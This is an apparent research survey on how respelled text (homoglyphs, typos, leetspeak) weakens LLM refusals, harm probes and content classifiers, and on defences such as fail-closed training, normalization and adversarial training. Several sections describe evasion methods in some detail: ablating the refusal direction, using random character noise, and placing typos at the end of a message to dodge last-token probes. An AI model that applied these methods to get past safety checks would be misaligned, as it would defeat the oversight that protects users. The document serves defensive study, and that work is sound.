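| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmless, homoglyphs |
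|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% refused | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused every request written in homoglyphs, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Results on the harmful requests alone don't show this, because all four models look safe on them.

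The homoglyphs were only part of the reason the models refused. As in most tests of this kind, the prompt also told the model that the text was encoded and asked it to work with the encoded text. When Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt with plain text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests and Qwen only 12%, so Llama was reacting mainly to the instructions and Qwen mainly to the homoglyphs.

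Zhang and colleagues tested whether more post-training helps by comparing the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers published at three stages of that training. For each version, they subtracted the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. Between the first stage and the last, this difference grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in homoglyphs. The training helped about as much with homoglyphs as with plain text, so the gap between them barely narrowed, from 35 points to 34. This is good evidence for a mild version of mismatched generalization, though it comes from one family of models.

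### Other explanations

Refusals may depend heavily on particular words. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), researchers replaced such words in harmful prompts that five Qwen3.5 models had refused. Refusals fell by 16 percentage points in the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and by 8 points in the largest (27 billion). On a second set of prompts, they fell by 16 points in the smallest model and 24 points in the largest. Misspelling one of these words could have the same effect as replacing it, even in a model that handles spelling well. As in Bin Safi's experiment, harmful answers increased only slightly, with their share of responses rising by less than 3 points in every model.

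Another possibility is that disguising a request blurs the model's own distinction between harmful and harmless. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's hidden states. Disguising the prompts lowered the probes' accuracy by about 20%, to around 80%. Much of the distinction therefore remained, and the disguises were not specifically misspellings.

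Work on how refusal develops fits the original hypothesis better. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that four open models acquired their moral understanding in pretraining, while the mechanism for refusing came almost entirely from later training. Refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal of harm and used little of the information behind the model's moral judgments, while refusal in Llama used more. A mechanism as narrow as OLMo-3's could easily miss a respelled request, although the experiments did not test any.

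According to *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), current frontier models that refuse a harmful task in chat do not always refuse it when they control a robot, even when nothing is misspelled.

Some apparent effects of misspelling are due to chance. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent a model 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each. A manual check found that about 42% of the requests got a successful answer at least once. An experiment that tries thousands of misspelled versions will therefore include some successes that repeating the original request would also have produced.

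### Training several independent refusal features

In 2024, researchers found that most models eventually answer a harmful request if someone tries enough randomly misspelled versions of it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes a training method that makes this attack much harder.

Their method builds on the discovery that refusal in many models depends largely on one direction in the hidden states. Researchers find it by averaging the hidden states for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. They can then remove it from any hidden state *h* by subtracting the part of *h* that points along the direction *r*:

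new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *r* / *r* · *r*) × *r*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *r* is (2, 0), then *h* · *r* is 6 and *r* · *r* is 4, so the new *h* is (3, 4) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4). Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Removing this one direction from Llama3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 92%. Coalson and Hong also found that six known attacks all weakened the direction, by up to 83%. They call such a model fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power fails. A fail-closed model would go on refusing after losing one of its refusal features. Their training repeats three steps ten times:

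1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it, along with every direction found in earlier rounds, whenever the model processes a harmful training request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its responses to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Because the old directions are unavailable, the model has to learn a new way to refuse in each round. After training, removing all ten directions from Llama3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers only to 1%. When Coalson and Hong instead removed only the newest direction in each round of training, removing all ten afterward raised the rate to 97%. The method probably does not produce ten working features, since only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests.

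Coalson and Hong tested random character noise on two models, with up to 7,200 versions of each request, and compared four other training methods. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to go back to refusing after a harmful opening. CAT and LAT train a model to withstand changes to its internal values, CAT at the input and LAT in later layers. DeepRefusal removes a single refusal direction at random places during training. The last two columns come from a separate test with 50 harmless requests that sound harmful.

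| Training | Llama2-7B: noise succeeds | Gemma2-2B: noise succeeds | Llama2-7B: harmless requests answered | Gemma2-2B: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 98% | 82% | 72% | 98% |
| Fail-closed | 14% | 12% | 46% | 88% |
| DeepRefusal | 24% | 8% | 60% | 34% |
| LAT | 20% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| Augmented refusal training | 58% | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| CAT | 22% | 48% | 20% | 64% |

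Fail-closed training did best on Llama2-7B. On Gemma2-2B, DeepRefusal and LAT did slightly better than fail-closed training, and augmented refusal training did equally well. All the noise results are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used only 50 requests. If so, the gap between 12% and 8% is two requests.

DeepRefusal reached 8%, but it left the model answering only 34% of the harmless requests. The model answered far more of them after fail-closed training, perhaps partly because the training data included 200 other requests from the same collection.

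Removing all the vowels from a request rarely produced harmful answers, even before fail-closed training. The rate averaged 3.5% across five untreated models and fell to 0.1% after the training.

The character-noise results come from models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. None of the models in the study reasons at length before answering, and Coalson and Hong caution that reasoning models may refuse by a different mechanism, to which the method might not apply.

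### How a typo disturbs a probe

A probe can flag a harmful request even when the chat model would not refuse it. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. It usually uses the hidden state of the last token in the user's message, because only that one can reflect the entire message.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, studied how ordinary typos affect such probes. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the capital of "Crance". It replied that the user probably meant France and answered correctly, but the hidden state at the end of the question was rotated 44 degrees from its position for the correctly spelled question.

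To measure this, the researchers replaced letters in 100 longer prompts with neighboring letters on the keyboard. At the token with the typo, the hidden state rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and the layer, while its length hardly changed. The final hidden states of two unrelated prompts were only about 35 degrees apart. A hidden state of length *R* that rotates by an angle θ moves a distance of 2*R* × sin(θ/2), so a rotation of 50 degrees moves it by 85% of its length. This distance limits how much a probe's score can change.

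The disturbance from a typo faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the final hidden state by only 4.7 degrees, a shift of 8% of its length. Edits at the end had more effect. Changing the final question mark to a full stop rotated the state by 7.9 degrees, and changing it to a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees. The rotation and its decay appeared in all three models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B).

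The probe results come from a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. David and colleagues trained a probe on 29 public datasets containing 168,440 messages, about a third of them malicious. They then applied up to five small edits to each test message, mostly near the end, such as a typo in the last word, a stray capital or a changed punctuation mark. The edits altered 3.3 characters on average.

At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the evasion rate rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The researchers also altered the harmless messages and kept the false positive rate at 1%, so adjusting the threshold could not have recovered the loss.

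The experiments also tested whether typos changed the chat models' own behavior. Another model compared 594 pairs of responses to normal and altered prompts, and judged that the chat models had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of the pairs. Among the 294 pairs with harmful requests, the decision to refuse changed in 27, with 15 changing toward answering and 12 toward refusing. Ordinary typos seem to reduce the consistency of refusals more than their frequency.

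Typos aimed at the most harmful words may lower probes' accuracy more. David and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such typos lowered it from about 95% to about 80% on four open models.

### Local typos, scattered typos and two remedies

Combining hidden states from several tokens protects a probe against typos that occur in only one place. David and colleagues compared five probe designs, most of them taken from work on probes for Google's Gemini models. They tested each design with the edits described above and with a typo in every other word.

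| What the probe uses | Detection lost to edits mostly near the end (points) | Detection lost to typos in every second word (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, with learned weights for each token | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, keeping only the strongest signals | 0.5 | 3.9 |

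Edits near the end did the most damage to the probe that used only the last token, because they fell right at the position it used. Making the probe more complex did not help, as a small neural network in the same position lost 12.5 points. All the other designs used enough unaffected tokens to compensate.

Scattered typos are harder to defend against because they leave few tokens undisturbed. Averaging over the whole message then hurts more than it helps, since it gives the disturbed tokens as much weight as the rest. The last two designs can give more weight to tokens that still carry a clear signal, but even they lost nearly 4 points. Most people make far fewer typos than one in every second word, and the researchers treat this rate as a stress test.

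David and colleagues also tried two ways of protecting the simple single-token probe without changing its design. One was to train it on messages with random combinations of typos, capitals and punctuation changes. The other was to add about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message and apply the probe to the hidden state at the end of that text. The system then discards the added text so that it cannot influence the chatbot's answer. The disturbance from a typo fades within about ten tokens, so most of it is gone by the end of the added text. Users cannot place a typo closer to the point where the probe is applied, because the system adds the text after their message ends.

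| Simple probe | Detection, normal text | Detection, edited text | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on typos | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Applied about 30 tokens later | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Reading later worked better and did not require the researchers to guess which typos people would make, as training on altered text generally does. It added less than 4 milliseconds when the model handled one request at a time. These results are for edits mostly near the end of a message, and typos scattered throughout could be harder to overcome.

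The advantage did not carry over to unfamiliar data. David and colleagues trained the probe repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. On the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless messages, the unprotected probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious messages in normal spelling, at a 1% false positive rate. Reading later raised that to 47.2%, but typos then lowered detection by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the unprotected probe. For a company whose users' messages differ from its training data, that difference could be a much bigger problem than typos.

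### Missing figures for frontier models

There seem to be no public figures for how often current frontier models refuse misspelled requests, or how often the classifiers around them catch these requests. A laboratory may have published some in a system card, the safety report released with a new model, but if so, they have attracted little notice. A published comparison of normal and misspelled requests would help show, for example, whether OpenAI's switch to rewarding safe answers has made spelling matter less.

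Outside tests of frontier models mix many kinds of attack. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports that 22.6% of 3,312 attempts on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Neither overall result isolates the effect of misspelling, because a model could do well either by handling altered spelling or because another layer of defense stops the request.

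Developers of smaller guard models sometimes publish more detail. Oblakov and colleagues, for example, reported their guard's error rates on both normal and altered text. The training data included 2,790 examples of leetspeak and 3,410 of phonetic respelling, two of the most relevant changes, but the altered test set contained neither.

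## Trials of normalization: rewriting text before it is classified

Normalization converts altered text back to standard spelling before the classifier receives it. The classifier does not change, so a platform can put a normalizer in front of any model, including a closed service that only its owner can retrain. But the normalizer has to infer what the writer meant, and every wrong inference alters the text again.

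### One sentence in five steps

Someone means to write "New material from Anja: 11 yards of soft cloth for 4XL shirts, very cheap", but posts an altered version. A hypothetical normalizer rewrites it in five steps:

| Step | Sentence after the step |
|---|---|
| As posted | Ｎｅｗ mаterial form Anja: 11 yards of s.o.f.t cl0th for 4XL shirts, very chepa |
| Compatibility normalization | New mаterial form Anja: 11 yards of s.o.f.t cl0th for 4XL shirts, very chepa |
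| Lookalike mapping | New material form Anja: 11 yards of s.o.f.t cl0th for 4XL shirts, very chepa (the first "a" in "material" is now Latin) |
| Separator removal | New material form Anja: 11 yards of soft cl0th for 4XL shirts, very chepa |
| Leetspeak reversal | New material form Anja: 11 yards of soft cloth for aXL shirts, very chepa |
| Spelling correction | New material form Anna: 11 yards of soft cloth for all shirts, very cheap |

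The normalizer repairs five of the six alterations and misses "form", which is a real word. It also changes two words that were correct, the seller's name and the shirt size. The final sentence reads smoothly enough that neither of these errors stands out.

**Compatibility normalization** merges different versions of the same character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines the usual form, NFKC, which converts special fonts, wide letters, circled numbers, superscripts and fractions to plain characters. For example, it turns "Ｎｅｗ" into "New". It leaves Cyrillic "а" unchanged because Unicode treats it as a different letter from Latin "a". NFKC never changes text that contains only ASCII, the 128 basic characters on an English keyboard, so it leaves ordinary leetspeak and typos as they are. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to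 arbitrary text". It turns 10⁵ into 105, for example.

**Lookalike mapping** replaces homoglyphs that NFKC leaves unchanged. In the detector test from *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, NFKC left the evasion rate for homoglyphs at 41%, while a lookup table of common lookalikes cut it to 2%.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a table of lookalike characters for checking whether two names, such as web addresses, look the same. The procedure separates accents from letters, drops invisible characters, replaces each character with a standard lookalike, and separates accents again. If two names give the same result, people could confuse them. The result can be gibberish, since nobody has to read it. For example, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase L, so "11 yards" becomes "ll yards". The Unicode Consortium says the mappings "should definitely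 not be used" to normalize names. A platform could use them as intended by converting both its list of banned words and a post before comparing the two. But changing "11 yards" to "ll yards" does not help a neural classifier that learned from ordinary text.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested two tables on nine detectors of AI-written text. The official table has 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters, and their own has 47 pairs. The official table undid 98% of the substitutions and the short one only 62%, but detection recovered no better with the official table. The official table also changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing. The short table did not increase false flags for any detector.

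The order of the steps also matters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo gives the example of the long "s" ("ſ") in old printing. NFKC turns it into "s", but the lookalike table turns it into "f", so a normalizer that uses the table first changes "teſt" to "teft". Running NFKC first avoids this.

**Separator removal** deletes characters inserted between letters. A simple rule looks for the same character in every second position, as in "s.o.f.t". That rule misses "mat.erial", which has only one full stop. Invisible characters are easier to find, but some languages need them. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible character called a zero-width non-joiner, and "names of" without it.

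**Leetspeak reversal** replaces digits and symbols with letters. The hypothetical normalizer leaves "11" alone because it contains no letters, but it would still change "4XL". Some digits also have more than one reading. A "1" replaces "l" in "c1oth" but "i" in "mater1al", and the "4" in "4ever" stands for a whole syllable.

**Spelling correction** replaces unknown words with similar known ones. The corrector in the example chooses the most common word within one edit, counting a swap of neighboring letters as a single edit. It repairs "chepa", but it also treats "Anja" and the damaged "aXL" as typos. Real correctors make many mistakes too, as the NoisyHate test showed.

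### Facebook's rules and embeddings

In their 2022 Facebook study, Bhalerao and colleagues tested a pipeline of this kind on the ten types of alteration they had identified. One rule removes characters that alternate with letters, which covers three of the types. Another converts lookalikes to the letters they imitate, using Unicode's table and a list of 38 symbol combinations, which covers two more. Neither rule handles the other five, which include typos and missing vowels.

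For those five, the researchers did not try to restore the original word. They changed the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in a model, so that similar spellings would have similar embeddings. The method starts by comparing each word with a fixed set of index words:

similarity = length of the shorter word ÷ edit distance

If the two words are identical, the similarity is twice the word's length. With "material" and "cereal" as the index words, the results are:

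| Word | Similarity to "material" | Similarity to "cereal" |
|---|---|---|
| material | 16 | 1.5 |
| m4terial | 8 | 1.5 |
| cloth | 0.6 | 1 |

"M4terial" starts out much closer to "material" than "cloth" does. The real system used about 385 index words. A small neural network, trained on which words appear near each other in Facebook posts, then turned the similarities into embeddings that also reflect meaning.

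The researchers altered every word of more than two letters in the test posts, choosing one of the ten types at random. They compared their embeddings with FastText, a standard method that builds a word's embedding from short runs of letters. These are the AUCs for detecting posts that fish for likes:

| System | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| New embeddings with both rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
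| FastText alone | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| FastText with both rules | 0.763 | 0.723 |

The paper's summary compares only the first two rows (and gives the 0.632 as 0.64), so it credits the new embeddings with a gain that came mostly from the rules. With the same two rules, FastText did better than the new embeddings on both original and altered posts. The rules recovered about 70% of what FastText had lost, without lowering its performance on original posts.

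The new embeddings, by contrast, did much worse on clean text. Treating similar spellings as similar words also blurs real differences, and the researchers expect that "probable" and "provable" would get the same similarities. They attribute FastText's lead to its larger number of parameters, which may also be part of the reason. Averaging the AUCs, which is only approximate, suggests that the new embeddings would beat FastText alone only on a platform where more than 58% of posts were altered. Few platforms can be anywhere near that figure.

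### Rules against known and unknown tricks

Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer, which Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, describe, uses only rules. It removes inserted characters, converts lookalikes and decorative fonts, and restores a list of toxic words that users often censor with punctuation. The researchers put it in front of five hate speech classifiers and altered 4,120 test texts with a program that imitates tricks from social media. The table averages the five classifiers' scores, out of 100:

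| Alteration | Without normalizer | With normalizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Unicode lookalikes | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Letters replaced with keyboard symbols | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The normalizer almost completely undid changes that swapped or added unusual characters, and it did not harm unaltered text. It recovered only part of the loss from inserted punctuation and spaces, and almost none of the loss from leetspeak and typos, which use characters that also appear in ordinary writing.

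Bitton and colleagues then asked security specialists to beat the normalizer. They began with tricks they had seen online and later got access to the normalizer's code. On the specialists' 98 texts, the average score was 39.5 without the normalizer and 41.3 with it. Bitton and colleagues conclude that the normalizer helps enough even against people who adapt to it, but a gain of less than two points hardly supports that. Many of the texts used leetspeak and typos, which the normalizer's rules did not cover.

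A developer can at least respond to a new trick quickly, by adding one normalization rule without retraining the classifier. This works better on a platform where a few tricks spread widely than on one where determined individuals each try their own.

*Baszta*, the 2026 report on a Polish safety classifier, added a similar normalizer. The normalizer converts Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes to Latin letters, rejoins spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and reverses leetspeak, but leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone. The researchers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's predictions changed. The classifier makes five predictions per prompt, one for each category of harm.

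| Alteration | Predictions changed, no normalizer | Predictions changed, with normalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| **Average** | **8.7%** | **3.0%** |

The report calls this test "a partly closed loop". The same people generated the alterations and then wrote a normalizer to reverse them, and three of the six kinds of alteration had also been in the classifier's training data. Such a test can overstate how much normalization helps. In Meta's results, one normalizer gained up to 28 points on program-made alterations but 1.8 on texts from people who were trying to beat it. Even in Baszta's test, most of the damage remained when several alterations were combined, as a determined person might do.

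All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test could not detect false positives from rewriting. This is a serious gap because the classifier, at the same settings, already flagged between 11% and 86% of harmless texts on four other Polish benchmarks.

### One spelling, several possible words

Normalizers fail partly because different words can produce the same altered string. Someone who sees "l_ke" can't tell from the letters whether the original word was "like", "lake" or "Luke". Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 English dictionary words that are one character away from "like", but their list leaves out "lake", "life" and "line", so the true number is higher. A corrector that uses only spelling has to choose among all these words.

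Other alterations lose information in the same way. A rule that shortens every run of a repeated letter to one turns "goood" into "god", and a rule that keeps two turns "sooo" into "soo". In Polish, "sąd" means "court" and "sad" means "orchard", so "sad" could be the intended word or "sąd" with its accent missing. *Baszta*'s normalizer doesn't restore missing accents because of this ambiguity, and because the classifier already handled them well.

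Context often makes a missing letter clear. The word "l_ke" must be "like" in "Please l_ke and share" and "lake" in "we swam in the l_ke". But in "I sold the _oat", the missing word could be "coat", "boat" or "goat". People who have read the earlier messages may know which one the writer means, but a classifier that scores each message separately has no access to that context.

Context can also lead to the wrong word, because a program that chooses the most likely reading tends to replace rare words with common ones, as BERT did when it chose "sceptre" over "spectre". In content moderation, the harmful reading may be the less likely one. The Chinese insult about a sheltered building, for example, contains nothing that would prompt a correction.

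### Language models as normalizers

A language model can use context to restore disguised words without a rule for each trick. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, tested this on homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike. They collected 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words from 1,000 real tweets, then used these spellings to alter an existing collection of tweets. This produced 29,846 altered tweets with known originals.

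The direct method prompted the model with a few examples to replace lookalikes with Latin letters. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model filled in the blanks. The indirect method does not depend on the model recognizing a particular lookalike, but it removes the character's shape, which is often the best clue to the intended letter.

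The researchers measured how similar the restored tweets were to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also normalized 700 real tweets by hand and ran four hate speech classifiers on each version. The last column gives the average of the classifiers' F1 scores.

| Normalization | Similarity, artificially altered tweets | Similarity, real tweets | F1, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
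| By hand | | | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Unidecode (a rule-based program) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the tweets with the direct method, the classifiers did almost as well as they did on tweets normalized by hand. About 61% of their flags were still correct, so the rewriting did not simply make more tweets look hateful. All of these tweets contained homoglyphs, so the test does not show what the model would do to ordinary posts.

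The study did not test a good lookup table, so it also doesn't show that a language model beats one. Unidecode converts foreign letters mainly by sound. Cyrillic "с" looks like a Latin "c" but stands for the sound "s", so "cloth" written with it becomes "sloth". A table based on shape would get this right. The language models' advantage should be with new lookalikes that no table lists yet. Cooper and colleagues found previously unseen ones in offensive tweets from every year between 2009 and 2022.

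The models also made mistakes that a table could not make. Both sometimes censored swear words they were supposed to restore, replacing letters with asterisks, which removed the evidence the classifier needed. Llama sometimes refused to rewrite offensive tweets, and with one set of examples in the prompt it refused 95% of them. In a check of 200 tweets restored by the indirect method, 15 from GPT-4o-mini and 20 from Llama still contained underscores.

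Running a language model on every post is slower and more expensive than using a table. A platform that can afford it could also skip the rewriting and use the model to classify posts as harmful or not. GPT-4o-mini did this well with misspelled misinformation. Rewriting makes more sense when the platform has to keep its existing classifier, or when moderators need to see which word the system substituted for the misspelled one.

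### What rewriting costs other writers

Carefully chosen rules reduce classifier performance very little on ordinary English. Meta's normalizer did not change scores on unaltered hate speech tests, and Facebook's two rules did not lower FastText's AUC. However, these tests contained almost nothing that the rules could damage.

Normalization can do more harm on multilingual platforms. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") consists entirely of letters that look Latin, so a lookalike table turns it into "cop". The normalizer in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, strips accents from letters, which does little harm in English but would turn the Polish word "sąd" ("court") into "sad" ("orchard"). A safer rule converts lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets, which would leave ordinary Russian words unchanged. However, it would miss words written entirely in lookalikes, which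 made up 172 (about 7%) of the disguises that Cooper and colleagues collected.

Spelling correction is the riskiest step for people whose normal spelling differs from the dictionary's. A corrector could turn the Scots word "bairn" ("child") into "barn". If someone with dyslexia types "definatly" for "definitely", a corrector could choose "defiantly", which is closer to the typed string, and make "I definatly disagree" sound hostile. Correction can also create a banned word. On a platform that flags "material", posts about "materia", the magic crystals in the Final Fantasy games, could be blocked because the corrector changed "materia" to "material".

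None of these trials measured how often that happens to people who write in dialect or have dyslexia. Measuring it would require harmless posts by these writers, scored with and without correction at the same threshold. Without that test, low false positive rates on standard English are weak evidence of the rates for these writers. Normalizers also expose people who disguise their words to avoid repression, so Bhalerao and colleagues urge developers to examine the ethics of each use before deploying one.

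Normalization can also protect harmless writers from false flags. Shill and Nandi set each detector to flag 1% of unaltered human documents as AI-written. After they inserted invisible characters into those documents, one detector flagged 98% of them. Removing the characters brought the figure back to 1%. People can introduce such characters without knowing it, for example by copying text from a web page.

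Delay is a smaller problem, at least for rule-based normalizers. Meta's normalizer took about 13 milliseconds per text, or 77 texts per second on one server. About 75 such servers could have handled Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day if the requests had been spread evenly. Bitton and colleagues still left out anything that required knowledge of words, because it would have been too slow.

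### Keeping the original text

A platform can limit the damage by scoring both the original and the rewritten text and flagging the post if either score is high enough. An error such as turning "4XL" into "aXL" then can't hide evidence that was in the original. But this doesn't help the "materia" players, whose posts are flagged on the rewritten version alone. It can also add false positives. If each version leads to 1% of harmless posts being flagged, the two together flag between 1% and 2%, so the platform has to raise its threshold and catches less abuse. Requiring both scores to be high would protect the "materia" players but would let respelled abuse through again.

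Unusual characters can also be evidence in themselves. The Unicode Consortium describes a test for strings that mix alphabets, which would catch "mаterial" with a Cyrillic "а". The test misses "Circ1e", because digits count as part of every alphabet, and it misses words spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes. It also flags harmless names such as "Toys-Я-Us". The Consortium recommends using such flags as one factor among many. That seems right for moderation too, because many people respell words for reasons other than abuse.

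*Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes a detector of AI-written text that normalizes each document, measures how far the result differs from the original, and gives its classifier both the original text and those measurements. The measurements differ between a document that needed many repairs and one that needed none, and the classifier learns how much weight to give them.

What the classifier learns from the difference depends on its training examples. The expanded training set in *Modeling the Attack* contained altered AI-written texts but no altered human ones. A detector trained on that set could learn to label any altered text as AI-written. Similarly, a safety classifier whose only altered training examples are harmful could learn to label any text with odd spelling as harmful. To prevent this, developers need to alter harmless training texts as well.

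Developers also have to decide whether to normalize the training texts. *DeBERTa-ConPara* at first normalized them, and found that this erased the altered examples the detector could have learned from. The final detector trains on the raw text and normalizes only the text it classifies.

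## Trials of training on altered text, and proofs within an edit distance

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than its input. Developers alter the spelling in some training examples, keep the original labels, and train the model on the result. This removes the need to work out which word each altered spelling stands for, but developers need access to the model.

### How the training works

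Each round has four steps:

1. Take a labeled text from the training set, such as "cheap material for sale".
2. Alter it, for example to "cheap m4terial for sale".
3. Give the altered copy the original's label.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss (a measure of its error) on both versions:

total loss = loss on the original + λ × loss on the altered copy

The weight λ sets how much the altered copy counts.

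The simplest training programs choose alterations at random. A more demanding version tries many changes to a text, keeps the one that raises the model's loss most, and continues from there. This search has to start again each round because the model changes during training, which makes this version much slower.

Training on random alterations helps little against an attacker who searches for typos that fool the model, because it prepares the model for typical typos and the search looks for unusual combinations. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on six language tasks, none of them about safety, and allowed one typo inside every word of the test sentences. BERT's average accuracy was 86.2% on normal text and 6.6% when a search chose the typos. Adding four randomly altered copies of each training example raised accuracy against the search only to 12.2% and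 lowered accuracy on normal text to 83.1%.

There are far too many possible spellings to train on them all. If each of the eight letters in "material" has three possible substitutes, every position has four options, which makes 4⁸ = 65,536 spellings. With ten substitutes per letter, there are 11⁸ = 214,358,881. An optional full stop in each of the seven gaps between letters multiplies either number by 128. Jones and colleagues count 431,842,320 versions of the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable", even with at most one typo per word and the first and last letters fixed. Adversarial training can therefore work only if a model trained on a small sample of spellings also handles the rest.

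### From one kind of noise to another

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained models that read words letter by letter to translate French into English, each on text altered in a different way. For the text with human errors, they took misspellings from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history and replaced about 40% of words. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

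| Training text | Tested on normal text | Tested on scrambled words | Tested on keyboard typos | Tested on human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| A mix of all three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model trained on one kind of noise learned to handle that kind and almost nothing else. Training on scrambled words even made keyboard typos harder to translate. The mixed model did well on every kind of noise in the test, but it had been trained on all of them, and it lost 5.5 points on normal text. Some of that loss may have come from the experiment's design, because the altered text replaced the normal training text instead of adding to it.

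A model trained on fully scrambled words also handled words with two neighboring letters swapped, scoring 39.5, but a model trained on swaps scored only 2.7 on fully scrambled words.

None of the artificial noise prepared the models for human errors. When Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 human errors in German, they found that 34% reflected the sound of the word and 32% were dropped letters. Their artificial noise included neither kind. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that, on the same translation benchmark, training with artificial noise alone improved the translation of text with many human errors. That noise included dropped letters, which may explain part of the disagreement. If so, whether such training helps with human errors depends on whether the artificial errors resemble them.

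### Early trials on toxicity classifiers

*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) applied the method to content moderation. The researchers collected 50,000 words associated with toxicity and altered them in comments by scrambling their letters, replacing letters with lookalikes or swapping in a similarly spelled word. Ten people rated a sample of 200 comments, which also contained some repeated harmless phrases, and found the altered versions about as toxic as the originals.

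The table shows how BERT performed before and after training on text altered by the same program. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, is calculated from the published detection rates and F1 scores. For the unaltered rows, the training text also contained repeated phrases.

| Test text | Detection before | Detection after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, altered | 61% | 70% | 59% | 51% |
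| Wikipedia comments, unaltered | 91% | 90% | 55% | 51% |
| Tweets, altered | 31% | 53% | 78% | 74% |
| Tweets, unaltered | 72% | 74% | 74% | 64% |

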